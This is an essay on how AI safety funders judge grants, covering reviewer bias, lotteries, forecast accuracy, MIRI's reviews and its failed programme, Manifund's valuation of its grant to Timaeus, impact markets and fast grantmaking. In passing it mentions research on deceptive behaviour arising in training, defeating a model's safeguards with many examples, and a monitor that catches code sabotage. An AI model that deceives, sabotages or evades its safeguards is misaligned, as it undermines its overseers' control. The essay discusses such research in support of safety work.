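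The evidence about novelty is weaker than the evidence about expertise, because researchers cannot randomly assign novelty to proposals. The novelty result is also based on only 689 of the 2,130 scores, since the researchers lacked some details about authors from outside the university. Without adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers argue that other features of the proposals had hidden the penalty, so their estimate of its size is only as reliable as their adjustments. They also could not rule out that highly novel projects really are worse on average. In an earlier version, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) reported that doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of the penalty.

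Reviewers may mark down new ideas even though NIH scores predicted the most cited papers. A paper can be highly cited without being very novel, and the NIH data included only proposals that had got past the reviewers. Together, the two results suggest that reviewers are good at spotting excellent work of a kind they already know. AI control was unfamiliar when Redwood started working on it, so twelve conventional reviewers might have turned it down as confidently as three would have.

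### Drawing lots

If reviewers can separate good proposals from bad ones but can't rank the good ones, a funder could stop trying to rank them. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers pick the best 20 percent of applications, and that the agency then choose among these at random or according to its priorities. The random option is a partial lottery, since an application must pass a quality check before it enters the draw.

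Several funders have used lotteries to award grants. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done so since 2013, according to Stafford's presentation on lottery trials. SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age* reports that the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the Austrian Science Fund used lotteries for schemes that support unusual ideas. It also says that the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties.

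In 2022 the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began a trial of partial randomisation in its Small Research Grants. Its fellows check whether each application is good enough, and a draw decides which of those that pass are funded. The Academy chose this method for simplicity and transparency, and to reduce the burden on assessors. After the change, applications rose from around 600 to over 1,100 a round, and about 60 percent passed the check, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*. Assessors therefore have nearly twice as many applications to check, though each decision is simpler than before.

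The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) also reported signs that winners came from a wider mix of ethnic backgrounds and institutions. Applications from Asian and British Asian researchers rose faster than applications overall. People who thought the old system was biased against them may have decided that it was now worth applying. These results don't show whether the research is better or worse.

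A lottery would also lose some citations. Suppose the NIH could fund only half the applications in its best 20 percentiles. Choosing the half with better scores would improve the average score by about 5 points compared with a draw. The larger NIH analysis found that each point goes with about 1.6 percent more citations, so the lottery would give up roughly 8 percent of the citations per grant. That loss may be acceptable if the lottery saves a great deal of reviewing or lets in ideas that reviewers dislike, but not if reviewers have to do just as much work to decide who enters the draw.

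In AI safety, a draw would suit small grants to people who seem about equally promising. It would also limit favouritism in a field where evaluators know many applicants, because an evaluator who helped a friend enter the draw couldn't decide whether the friend won. The funder would have to exclude harmful projects first. A draw makes little sense for a grant like Resolution's $160 million, because there are too few similar laboratories to choose from.

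### What grantmakers' forecasts show

Open Philanthropy has tested its own foresight more directly. In early 2016 its staff began recording numerical forecasts about their grants (*Internal Forecasts*). A typical forecast might give a 70 percent chance that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due (Prieto 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*). They had marked 382 of these as true and 361 as false, and had not yet marked the rest either way.

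Prieto used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A 70 percent forecast earns 0.09 if the event happens (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it does not. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50 percent would score 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, which is slightly better than guessing. A forecaster would score about the same by giving every event either a 68 or a 32 percent chance, if those chances were accurate. Prieto compares the staff's score with the 0.21 that untrained volunteers scored in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, though they answered different questions.

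The staff's forecasts were mostly well calibrated, so events they gave a 60 percent chance happened about 60 percent of the time. They were weaker at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. According to Prieto, Muehlhauser suggests this may be because making that distinction takes careful research, and staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto is not sure that spending longer would be worth it.

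They were also overconfident when they felt nearly certain. Events they gave more than a 90 percent chance happened only slightly more than half the time. There were only eight such forecasts, so the size of the overconfidence is unclear. Someone who wants a grant approved may also be tempted to sound more confident in it than they are.

Low-probability forecasts are more relevant to Karnofsky's hits-based giving, which depends on getting small chances roughly right. For events that staff gave a chance of 10 percent or less, the average forecast was 6 percent, but 12 percent of the events happened. The difference may be luck, because there were fairly few of these forecasts.

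The overall score is limited evidence about whether funders can predict which research will succeed. The person who made a forecast usually also decided whether it had come true, and could choose easy questions. The figures cover all of Open Philanthropy's causes, including farm animal welfare and vaccines, with no separate result for AI safety. Many of the questions were about things like whether a grantee would hire staff or Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. A grantmaker could predict all of these correctly and still fund research that makes no difference to the risk from AI.

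A funder could fix some of these problems easily. Each forecast could include at least one question about the research itself, such as whether two named outside experts will consider the main result important after three years. Someone other than the grantmaker could score that question. The funder could also make forecasts about applications it rejects, because many of those projects find money elsewhere.

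### Comparing funded and rejected applicants

To learn whether it chose better projects than it turned down, a funder has to follow both groups, because forecasts about funded projects can't show this. The simplest method is to look up everyone who applied three years earlier and compare the work of funded and rejected applicants. But if the funded applicants have done more, the money may be the reason, even if the funder chose them badly.

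A lottery can separate the two explanations. In New Zealand, researchers treated the Health Research Council's funding lottery as a randomised trial, comparing winners with applicants who had passed the same check but lost the draw. They followed 88 people for an average of 3.8 years. The results were inconclusive on whether the funding increased later research output, according to HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, described the study as a proof of concept and plans to study the British Academy's larger lottery.

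An AI safety funder could design a trial that also tests its own judgement. Suppose it receives 400 applications for grants of $50,000. Its managers score them all, reject 150 as unsound or possibly harmful, and fund the 50 they like best. They then draw lots to fund 100 of the remaining 200. Three years later, outside researchers judge the work of all 250 applicants who weren't rejected, without knowing which were chosen by the managers, which were chosen by lot and which got nothing.

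Comparing the 100 winners of the draw with the 100 losers would show what the money achieved. Comparing the managers' 50 favourites with the 100 winners would show whether the managers could predict which applicants would succeed, because everyone in both groups received the same grant. If the favourites did no better, the managers could spend their ranking time on finding more applicants instead.

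With 100 people in each group, the first comparison could reliably detect a rise in the share of successful projects from about 40 to 60 percent. The second would need a slightly larger difference, about 40 versus 65 percent. The 150 grants would cost $7.5 million, which is about two and a half years of the Long-Term Future Fund's estimated giving but less than half of what Lightcone Commons expected to distribute in its first round. Some applicants who missed out would find money elsewhere, which would make the grants look less useful than they were. The trial would not test whether managers can recognise a Resolution, because nobody could afford 150 grants of that size.

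## Can the results be measured well enough to guide funding?

A trial like that needs outside judges who can tell, three years later, which projects succeeded. They could read the papers, but funders of AI safety research also hope that AI companies or governments will use the research, and that this will make a catastrophe less likely.

### From a grant to a lower risk

In January 2024 a Manifund regrantor gave $190,000 to a PhD student and an undergraduate who wanted to test AI models for dangerous knowledge. The students paid consultants to develop 3,600 questions about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Manifund calls the resulting WMDP benchmark the standard test of such knowledge in research on unlearning, the attempt to remove that knowledge from a model. The table traces the grant's possible effects.

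| Step | What a funder can observe | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| From grant to research | The questions and a paper exist | Whether the questions cover what an attacker would need to know |
| From research to practice | Other researchers use the questions, and a developer may report a lower score after unlearning | Whether the developer would have done much the same without them |
| From practice to lower risk | Almost nothing | Whether anyone who wanted to build a weapon failed because of it |

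Suppose a funder thinks that a project has a 50 percent chance of producing a sound result, that developers have a 20 percent chance of adopting a sound result, and that adoption has a 10 percent chance of preventing some serious harm. The project then has a 1 percent chance of preventing the harm (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1). A sound result raises that to 2 percent, and adoption raises it to 10 percent. But the funder's estimate of the chance that adoption prevents the harm is still a guess. If the true chance is 1 percent, the funder has overrated the project tenfold, and would not learn this from the sound result or its adoption.

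Proxy measures such as adoption are most useful for comparing similar projects. Two unlearning tests would reduce risk in about the same way, so a funder can reasonably prefer the one that more developers use. But the funder cannot tell from adoption figures whether either test was a better use of money than a campaign for regulation.

### What the usual proxies miss

Citations show that other researchers noticed a paper. They don't measure its influence on people who don't write papers, and they don't cover unpublished work. A mediocre paper in a field of 500 researchers can also get more citations than an excellent one in a field of ten. Researchers can raise their count by splitting one result into several papers or by trading citations with friends.

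Adoption of a method is closer to what a funder wants. Manifund regrantors gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which began as an idea for a game and became a set of free tools for studying the inside of AI models. DeepMind and Anthropic now use them. But companies are most likely to adopt methods that are cheap or improve their products. A funder that rewarded adoption would favour these over an expensive safeguard that companies resist, even if the safeguard did more good. A researcher who wanted companies to adopt a safety test could also make it easy for their models to pass.

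It is easy to count how many people go on to jobs in AI safety after a grant or training programme, but harder to tell whether the funding made the difference. Joseph Bloom received $25,000 from Manifund regrantors in 2023 for six months of research, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. He had already been doing independent research for six months before the grant, so he might have ended up there anyway. A training programme can improve its figures by admitting people who would almost certainly have found such jobs without it, or by using a broad definition of which jobs count. Every move into a job also counts as progress, even when someone leaves more useful independent work to take it.

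Follow-on funding shows that a grantee persuaded another funder. It is stronger evidence of good work if the second funder investigated the work itself than if it was mainly impressed by the first funder's grant. Grantees can also raise more money by spending more time on fundraising. A funder's own spending has a similar weakness, because any funder could increase its total just by making larger grants. Coefficient Giving describes its rising totals as a proxy for how many exciting opportunities it is finding, though it says that moving money is not its goal.

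Manifund tried to rank its past regrants by asking Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to look through them all. This method covers every grant instead of a few favourites. Six of Claude's top eight appear in Manifund's published list of successes. But an AI system looking for signs of success will mostly find the same papers, jobs and later grants that a person would, and will have the same trouble judging what they mean.

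### Expert reviews of MIRI's research

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried a more direct approach and asked experts to read the work of one grantee, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year and worked mainly on "agent foundations", mathematical theory about how a highly reliable AI system should reason. For example, it studied how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove.

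MIRI chose five of its best recent results, favouring work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what extra researchers would contribute. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, reviewed four of the papers, with two advisers reading each. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, on a method called logical induction, was unpublished and confidential, so only one adviser and Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's plans.

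The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. In Open Philanthropy's summary of its advisers' view, the total output was comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. The advisers also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems.

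MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have enough time to discuss the work. If MIRI was right, the reviews were nearly useless as a test. Suppose a funder thought there was a 50 percent chance of real progress. If reviewers would be unimpressed 90 percent of the time when there was no progress and 80 percent of the time when there was, an unimpressed review should lower the funder's estimate only to 47 percent. If real progress would leave them unimpressed only 30 percent of the time, the same review should lower it to 25 percent. Open Philanthropy had no way to find out whether the true rate was closer to 80 or 30 percent.

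It did have a reason to take MIRI's warning seriously, because Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. In the medical school competition, the scientists closest to a proposal gave it lower scores, so Christiano's optimism is hard to dismiss as the usual effect of expertise. But a person who has spent years on an unusual problem may overrate its importance.

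Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 rather than $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for several more researchers. It was unsure of its verdict, valued MIRI's unusual perspective and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human values. Some of the money was thanks for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy thought a case could be made for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, so even this expensive review had not narrowed the choice much.

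### What happened to MIRI afterwards

Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment in two years, but it increased its support for MIRI after one. The table shows its four general support grants to MIRI, which totaled about $14.6 million.

| Year | Grant | Length | Main reason for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Staff judgement after the expert reviews |
| 2017 | $3.75 million | Three years | A very positive new review of logical induction |
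| 2019 | $2.65 million | Two years | Combined judgements of a committee |
| 2020 | $7.70 million | Two years | Combined judgements of the same committee |

The new review in 2017 came from a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research, on balance, after considering its advisers' opinions, but it was more confident that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It also worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI, because it had since made other grants in the field.

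A hits-based funder has reason to fund work even if only one informed person supports it. But Open Philanthropy had already consulted about a dozen people, and the more people it asked, the more likely it was to find an enthusiast by chance.

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy still saw the pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as before. It based the amount of its grant on the judgements of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019). It used the same method in 2020, and published no new assessment of the research with either grant. MIRI (2020) calculated that it would now receive $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, about 60 percent of its expected budget. This annual amount was nearly nine times the 2016 rate.

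Eight months later MIRI announced that its main research programme had "largely failed". Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the programme had tried to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. He and MIRI's founder no longer had enough hope in the programme to keep it as their main focus. Progress was too slow for a field that might have limited time. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the work. MIRI also decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans.

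The failure does not prove that the 2016 reviewers were right, because they mainly assessed agent foundations and the failed programme was a different one that MIRI started in 2017. MIRI kept most of the 2017 programme's work private, so outside experts could not have reviewed it in the same way.

By early 2024 MIRI's top priorities were public communication and policy. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about international agreements to stop frontier AI development. In a longer account, MIRI said neither it nor the rest of the field had made much progress compared with what was needed. One staff member disagreed with the new emphasis and argued in a footnote that research was still MIRI's main strength in the longer run.

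A funder could reach different verdicts on the $14.6 million. MIRI itself says the largest research programme the money helped pay for did not work. But core support kept together a team that admitted the failure and moved to work it thought more useful. Some of the benefit may also have come from what staff did later. Evan Hubinger, for example, worked at MIRI in 2020 and went on to help fund several other projects as a Manifund regrantor. To give MIRI credit for this, Open Philanthropy would have to know what he would have done if he had not worked there.

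### A quick review of 23 grants

Reviewing a single organisation in depth can take hundreds of hours. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried a much quicker review of grants the Long-Term Future Fund had made in November 2018 and April 2019, when it was making many small, speculative grants and publishing its reasons. The larger round, described in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), went to 21 grantees.

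Sempere searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums where people in the field publish their work, then compared what he found with what he thought the fund had hoped for. He worked mostly alone and deliberately kept the searches short. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. The table shows how he rated the other 23.

| Rating | Grants | Money |
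|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, did at least as well as expected. They received about 41 percent of the money. Both figures are very uncertain because there was too little information to judge six other grants. The success rate is 48 percent if all six failed and 74 percent if all six succeeded. Measured by money, the range is wider, from 41 to 76 percent, because those six grants were larger than average.

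Sempere at first took a lack of information about a grant as a bad sign. When he followed up some of these grants, he found the grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. A funder that relied on quick searches would treat such grantees unfairly and encourage future ones to spend more time promoting themselves.

The ratings also depend on what Sempere expected. A project with little chance of success has done about as well as anyone should have expected if it produces nothing, while a safe project could do a great deal of good and still disappoint. Sempere found the results intuitively disappointing but thought they might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. To judge whether it was, the fund would need a record of the odds of success it gave each grant at the time.

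Sempere published two of his assessments in full. One was of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, whose AI safety videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time. Miles's next nine videos averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated that the grant had bought views for about 7 cents each, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income, and rated it more successful than expected. But he pointed out that its value depends mainly on whether the viewers became researchers or donors, or changed society in some other way, and he could not measure that.

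The other was $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rational thinking and effective altruism. Its organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept it open until 2020 and that it had since covered its own costs, with 8 to 12 online events a week. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, but he thought the case for its impact was about the same as three years earlier. Kocherga had done what it promised, but the fund had learned very little about whether that work was worth $50,000.

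The review found that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do much better than those trying something for the first time, which a funder could use straight away. The difference may partly reflect the review's method, since an experienced video maker, for example, is easier to find online than a beginner. The finding also fits a harsh system in which people have to work for free until they have proved themselves.

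Sempere kept the ratings of individual grantees private, though he shared them with some of the fund's managers. He worried that publishing them would hurt people who had taken reasonable risks, and that some of them could be wrong. He was surprised that nobody had done such a review before. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, later commented on Manifund that he knew of very little public analysis of what AI safety organisations achieve. With a few days' work, a fund could at least learn which grantees it had lost track of, and then ask them what happened.

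### How $143,000 became $7.6 million

Manifund's regrantors gave about $143,000 in August 2023 to what became Timaeus, a group studying how structure forms inside an AI model during training. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was joining Resolution, which had received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A calculation in Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* treats Timaeus as a start-up and its early donors as investors.

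Manifund (2026) credited Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million. That is about 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised from all its donors in 2023. At that rate of return, the $143,000 that Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus would be worth about $7.6 million. The regrantors had given away $5.2 million in total, so Manifund concluded that this one grant would more than pay for the whole programme.

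The answer changes a great deal under other reasonable assumptions.

| Assumption | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's own | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| Credit Timaeus with half of Resolution's grant | 133 times | $19.1 million |
| Credit Timaeus with 5 percent of it | 13 times | $1.9 million |
| Count only the $108 million that Resolution is sure to get | 36 times | $5.15 million |
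| Let later donors dilute the first ones' stake | 27 times | $3.9 million |
| Value Timaeus by its grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025 | 6 times | $0.8 million |

The dilution figure follows from Manifund's comparison with start-ups, which assumes that each year's donors buy the same fraction of the organisation. If that fraction is 20 percent and the organisation issues new shares each time, each later round leaves the first donors with 80 percent of the stake they held before it. After three such rounds, in 2024, 2025 and 2026, they hold about 51 percent of their original stake. Manifund's calculation leaves out this dilution.

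The last row shows how much the result depends on a single decision. Timaeus received $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, so the same method would have valued Manifund's grant at about $0.8 million that year. A year later the value was nine times higher, mainly because Coefficient Giving had agreed to fund Resolution.

That decision lacks most of the features that make a market price informative, though Manifund treats it as one. An investor who overpays for shares in a start-up loses money, and other investors can bid if the price looks too low. Coefficient Giving was the only buyer, and it will get no money back whether or not Resolution's research turns out to be useful. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety also rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so an organisation could receive a much larger grant without its work having become more valuable.

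The size of a grant also reflects what the work costs. If Resolution found a way to do the same research for half the money, Manifund's method would halve the estimated value of its early grant to Timaeus, even though a start-up that halves its costs normally becomes more valuable.

Even if Resolution is worth all its funding, Manifund still has to show what its own grant changed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000 later the same autumn. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, said Manifund's money let the team start months earlier. Those months may have been very useful, but if Timaeus would have found the money anyway, Manifund can take credit for the earlier start but not for a quarter of everything that came later.

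Manifund is also open about starting from its best results, and argues that a few successes can prove the value of a hits-based programme. Kremer reasoned similarly about USAID's innovations, but he measured higher earnings and fewer accidents, while Manifund measured another funder's grants. Manifund deserves some credit for foresight, because Richardson named the Timaeus grant as one of the programme's best in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, though he called his views low-confidence. He wrote this while Manifund was raising money for 2025, long before Resolution existed.

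Part of Apollo Research became a company in which investors can buy actual shares. Manifund estimates that the company raised about $20 million in 2026, which would imply a return of about ten times on Manifund's regrants. The investors who set the share price can lose their money, but they are presumably betting on Apollo's profits, and a profitable testing company does not necessarily make AI safer.

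### Paying for results after the fact

Manifund would like its regrantors to hold real, rather than imaginary, investments in the projects they fund. In retroactive funding, a funder pays for work that has already proved valuable. An impact market adds investors, who pay for the work at the start in return for a share of any later reward. In such a market, the regrantors could have sold their stake in Timaeus when it joined Resolution and spent the money on new projects.

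Suppose a project costs $50,000 and has a 10 percent chance of success. An investor who pays the whole cost and owns the whole reward breaks even on average if success earns $500,000. The funder who pays the reward does not have to predict which projects will succeed or pay for failures. Investors who choose projects well grow richer and gain influence, while those who choose badly run out of money. The system would settle many disputes about who judges research well, as long as somebody can recognise success at the end.

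Suppose investors back 100 projects, five of which turn out to be valuable. The final judges recognise four of the five, but they also mistake one in ten of the other 95 for successes. They will reward 13 or 14 projects, and only about 30 percent of the reward money will go to valuable work. Investors will learn to look for projects that impress the judges, so if judges reward citations or large later grants, investors will fund projects likely to produce them.

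People have tried retroactive funding mainly where judges can see some of the results. Optimism, a cryptocurrency network, has paid developers of free software for past work since 2021. Its voters could see how many people used a program, and in 2024 Optimism tried tying rewards more directly to such measurements. In 2023 the blog Astral Codex Ten and Manifund tested an impact market with $20,000 for forecasting projects. Neither trial shows that judges could price research meant to prevent a disaster.

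Impact markets can also encourage dangerous projects. An investor can lose only the original $50,000, even if the project does millions of dollars' worth of damage. A project with a 10 percent chance of great success and a 20 percent chance of great harm may therefore be a good investment despite being bad for the world. The final funder could refuse to reward any project that seemed reckless at the start, but it would have to judge this without being swayed by the outcome.

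A reader of Manifund's post suggested a more modest scheme, similar to the speculation grants that SFF and Lightcone Commons already use. When a large funder such as Coefficient Giving supports a group, it would use part of its grant to repay any small funder that had backed the group earlier. Small funders would then gain by moving first instead of waiting for the large funder to decide. Repayment would depend on the large funder's approval and require no estimate of the project's value, so the scheme would reward small funders for predicting what Coefficient Giving likes, even when its judgment is wrong.

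### Judging advocates over time

People who fund political campaigns have struggled with similar problems for longer. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation official, proposed that funders mostly stop evaluating individual campaigns and instead evaluate the people and organisations that run them.

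Their main example compares two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform and supporters of limits on greenhouse gases both had plenty of money and spent years building coalitions. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, while the climate bill never reached a vote on the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck. A funder that judged the campaigns by their results could have rewarded one group of advocates and abandoned another that was equally skilled.

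Interim goals can mislead too. A small legal victory may satisfy politicians that they have dealt with a problem, or may provoke opponents to organise. Successful tactics stop working once everyone copies them. Mass phone calls to Congress, for example, lost their effect because so many groups arranged them. Teles and Schmitt wanted funders to look instead for grantees that can notice changes and adapt, and to judge a whole portfolio over as many years as possible. They also wanted grant officers to read what their grantees write and learn whom policymakers listen to. An organisation that keeps losing its young staff to better jobs might be doing well, because it is training people for the whole field.

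Levine, a scholar of civic life, admired the paper but noted in *how to evaluate advocacy* that it contained little data and relied on its authors' experience. Other specialists thought funders could be more systematic. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* lists nine conditions for a campaign's success, such as effective champions and good timing, to use alongside expert judgement. In a reply to Teles and Schmitt in the same publication, professional evaluators described asking advocates to state their assumptions early and then checking which ones were wrong. This is a useful compromise because a funder can test an assumption, such as that a certain senator is willing to sponsor a bill, even if the campaign fails for other reasons.

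Much of Teles and Schmitt's advice applies to AI governance, where a new model or an election can ruin a good campaign. It also describes roughly what AI safety funders already do. Open Philanthropy, for example, was judging the advocate when it doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes", and the head of CAIP complained that nobody explained that judgement. Teles and Schmitt's method gives rejected applicants few grounds for appeal. It also relies on reputation, which they warned could be too harsh when organisations compete for money and too generous when their leaders are friends, and both conditions are common in AI safety.

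Teles and Schmitt's advice to judge the team suits research less well than campaigning. A campaign can fail even when its arguments are good, but another laboratory can check whether an experiment works. A funder that judged only researchers' general ability would ignore some of its best evidence. Long track records are also scarce. Resolution is a new organisation, and a funder that expects transformative AI within a few years can't wait ten to see whether its leaders adapt well. Judging the team makes most sense for theoretical work like MIRI's, where the results are hardest to assess. MIRI showed that it could abandon a failed plan, which Teles and Schmitt would count in its favour, but that ability is useful only if the team eventually finds a plan that works.

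### What failures, delays and repeated experiments can teach

Soares could not say whether MIRI's programme had failed because the team carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard or because the theory was wrong. In the first case, a funder might pay a better team to try the same plan. In the second, it might wait until researchers have better tools, and in the third, it might stop funding that approach. MIRI's privacy made it difficult for outsiders to help decide which explanation was right. A funder could keep sensitive work private and still pay two or three trusted outside researchers to read it and write down why they think it failed.

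Funders can also learn from work that grantees decided not to do. When Timaeus applied to Manifund in 2023, it said that it would produce papers and expected to find out whether its approach had "legs". In a later application, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus said that the first project had validated the approach. In its *Final update and close-out* (2026), it explained what became of the projects it had planned. One strand, on whether a training process favours simple but deceptive behaviour, led to two papers. The team did not pursue another strand, on defeating a model's safeguards by giving it many examples, and studied related questions instead. A funder can learn more about the research from a list like this than from the size of Resolution's grant, though the claim that the approach worked still comes from the people who invented it.

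A missed deadline is weak evidence on its own, because good researchers often underestimate how long things take. Suppose good teams miss 40 percent of their deadlines and bad teams miss 80 percent. A funder that starts out 50 percent confident that a team is good should lower that to 33 percent after one missed deadline and to 11 percent after three in a row. This assumes that each delay has a separate cause. If a supplier delivered computers late and that caused all three, the funder learns little more from three missed deadlines than from one.

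Independent replication, in which another team repeats the work, can show a funder whether a result is true. Suppose a team reports that its monitor catches 95 percent of attempts to sabotage computer code. A second team could run the monitor on a newer model and write its own attacks. If the monitor caught only 60 percent of them, the funder would learn of a weakness that citations might not reveal for years. The second team should not be a close ally or a rival, and the funder should promise to publish the result either way.

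Replication would not have settled the argument about MIRI, because other mathematicians could have confirmed a proof about logical induction while the advisers still doubted that it would make any AI system safer. Replication works best for claims that a method does something measurable, which are also the claims that AI companies and governments are most likely to act on. If the original study cost $1 million and its code is available, another team could perhaps check the main result for $100,000. A funder should usually pay for this check before it spends $10 million on extending the method, or before a government requires companies to use it.

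## How fast should money move, and for how long should it be promised?

Repeating an experiment before paying to extend it might take six months, and many AI safety funders now think they have little time to spare. Coefficient Giving has spent the past year and a half trying to make decisions faster, and gives two main reasons. Many experts expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, sooner than they used to, possibly within a few years. Coefficient Giving also thinks large new donors may enter the field, and it wants organisations to be big enough by then to use the money well.

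The second reason is that hiring takes time. An organisation has to advertise posts, interview candidates and wait for them to leave their current jobs, so Coefficient Giving thinks money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years. If a funder decides a month earlier, every later step can happen a month earlier. The time saved can be longer if, for example, a professor who hears too late would have to teach for another year.

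A delay matters more if the research has less time to be useful. If transformative AI is three years away and a project will be useless afterwards, waiting six months for a decision uses up a sixth of that time, compared with a twentieth if it is ten years away. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety work is unsure about the forecasts and thinks most of its grants would be worth making even if AI arrives later. That is a good reason to make the grants, but a weaker reason to make them quickly.

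### Twelve days for $10 million

Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations, removed steps that caused delays, and reduced the number of people who must approve a typical grant. It approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation. The much larger grant to Resolution took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. More than half of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

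Other funders are promising quick answers. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals on the role of countries other than the United States and China, offered a first reply within four weeks and a decision within eight. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million.

Twelve days was enough time for the funder of Tsimerman's grant to confirm that he is an outstanding mathematician. But he is founding an institute to get other mathematicians working on AI safety, and *Open Thread 451* reports that he aims to hire 10 to 30 of them by January and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. His theorems are weak evidence that he can manage 100 people, or that they will find safety problems that mathematics can solve. Another month of interviews might not have settled either question. Coefficient Giving can learn more by watching how the institute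 spends its initial grant, provided it is willing to stop the funding if things go badly.

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2026), appealed for people to join Coefficient Giving. Some commenters debated how carefully grantmakers need to work. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, pointed out that SFF's temporary evaluators move millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. He thought that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same. Muehlhauser replied that what he knew about some of SFF's grantees made him doubtful, and he wondered whether people with more time and context would have made the same choices.

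Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote in the same discussion that the field was requiring less rigorous investigations than a year earlier, though he stressed that this was only his impression. Another commenter cited the 2017 grant to OpenAI as a reason for care, but a longer investigation would not necessarily have predicted Microsoft's investment two years later.

A longer review is more worthwhile when transformative AI is further away or a bad project could do serious harm. Suppose a funder is considering ten grants of $10 million each. It can approve them all today, or spend two more months investigating and discover that one is worthless. Each of the other nine would produce benefits worth $20 million, spread evenly over the 36 months until transformative AI arrives. The delay costs each good project about $1.1 million in benefits, or $10 million altogether,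 and rejecting the worthless one saves $10 million, so the two choices are equally good. If transformative AI were ten years away, the same delay would cost only $3 million, and the funder should investigate. Even with only 36 months left, it should investigate if the bad project would do serious harm.

The extra time is probably better spent looking for harm, dishonesty or a missing skill than ranking good proposals, since the medical reviewers did that not much better than chance. A funder can also pay the first few months' costs immediately and investigate the rest of the grant while the team starts work.

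### Grants in 48 hours

The best-known trial of very fast grants took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. The economist Tyler Cowen, the software entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants in April 2020, after finding that leading virologists were still waiting for permission to spend their existing grants on the new virus. They launched it about ten days after having the idea. Scientists could apply in less than half an hour, and the first winners had their grants within 48 hours, though later rounds took up to two weeks. The founders wrote in Future, an online magazine, that the NIH typically takes 200 to 600 days.

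Fast Grants raised more than $50 million in 2020 and made over 260 grants, or roughly $190,000 each. Its 20 reviewers, mostly people early in their careers, considered more than 6,000 applications and spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours each. That is four to eight minutes per application, less than SFF's nine. At least three people reviewed every application that won, but strong support from one or two was enough. Winners had to publish their results openly and send a one-paragraph progress update each month. They could switch to a different project as long as it concerned COVID-19.

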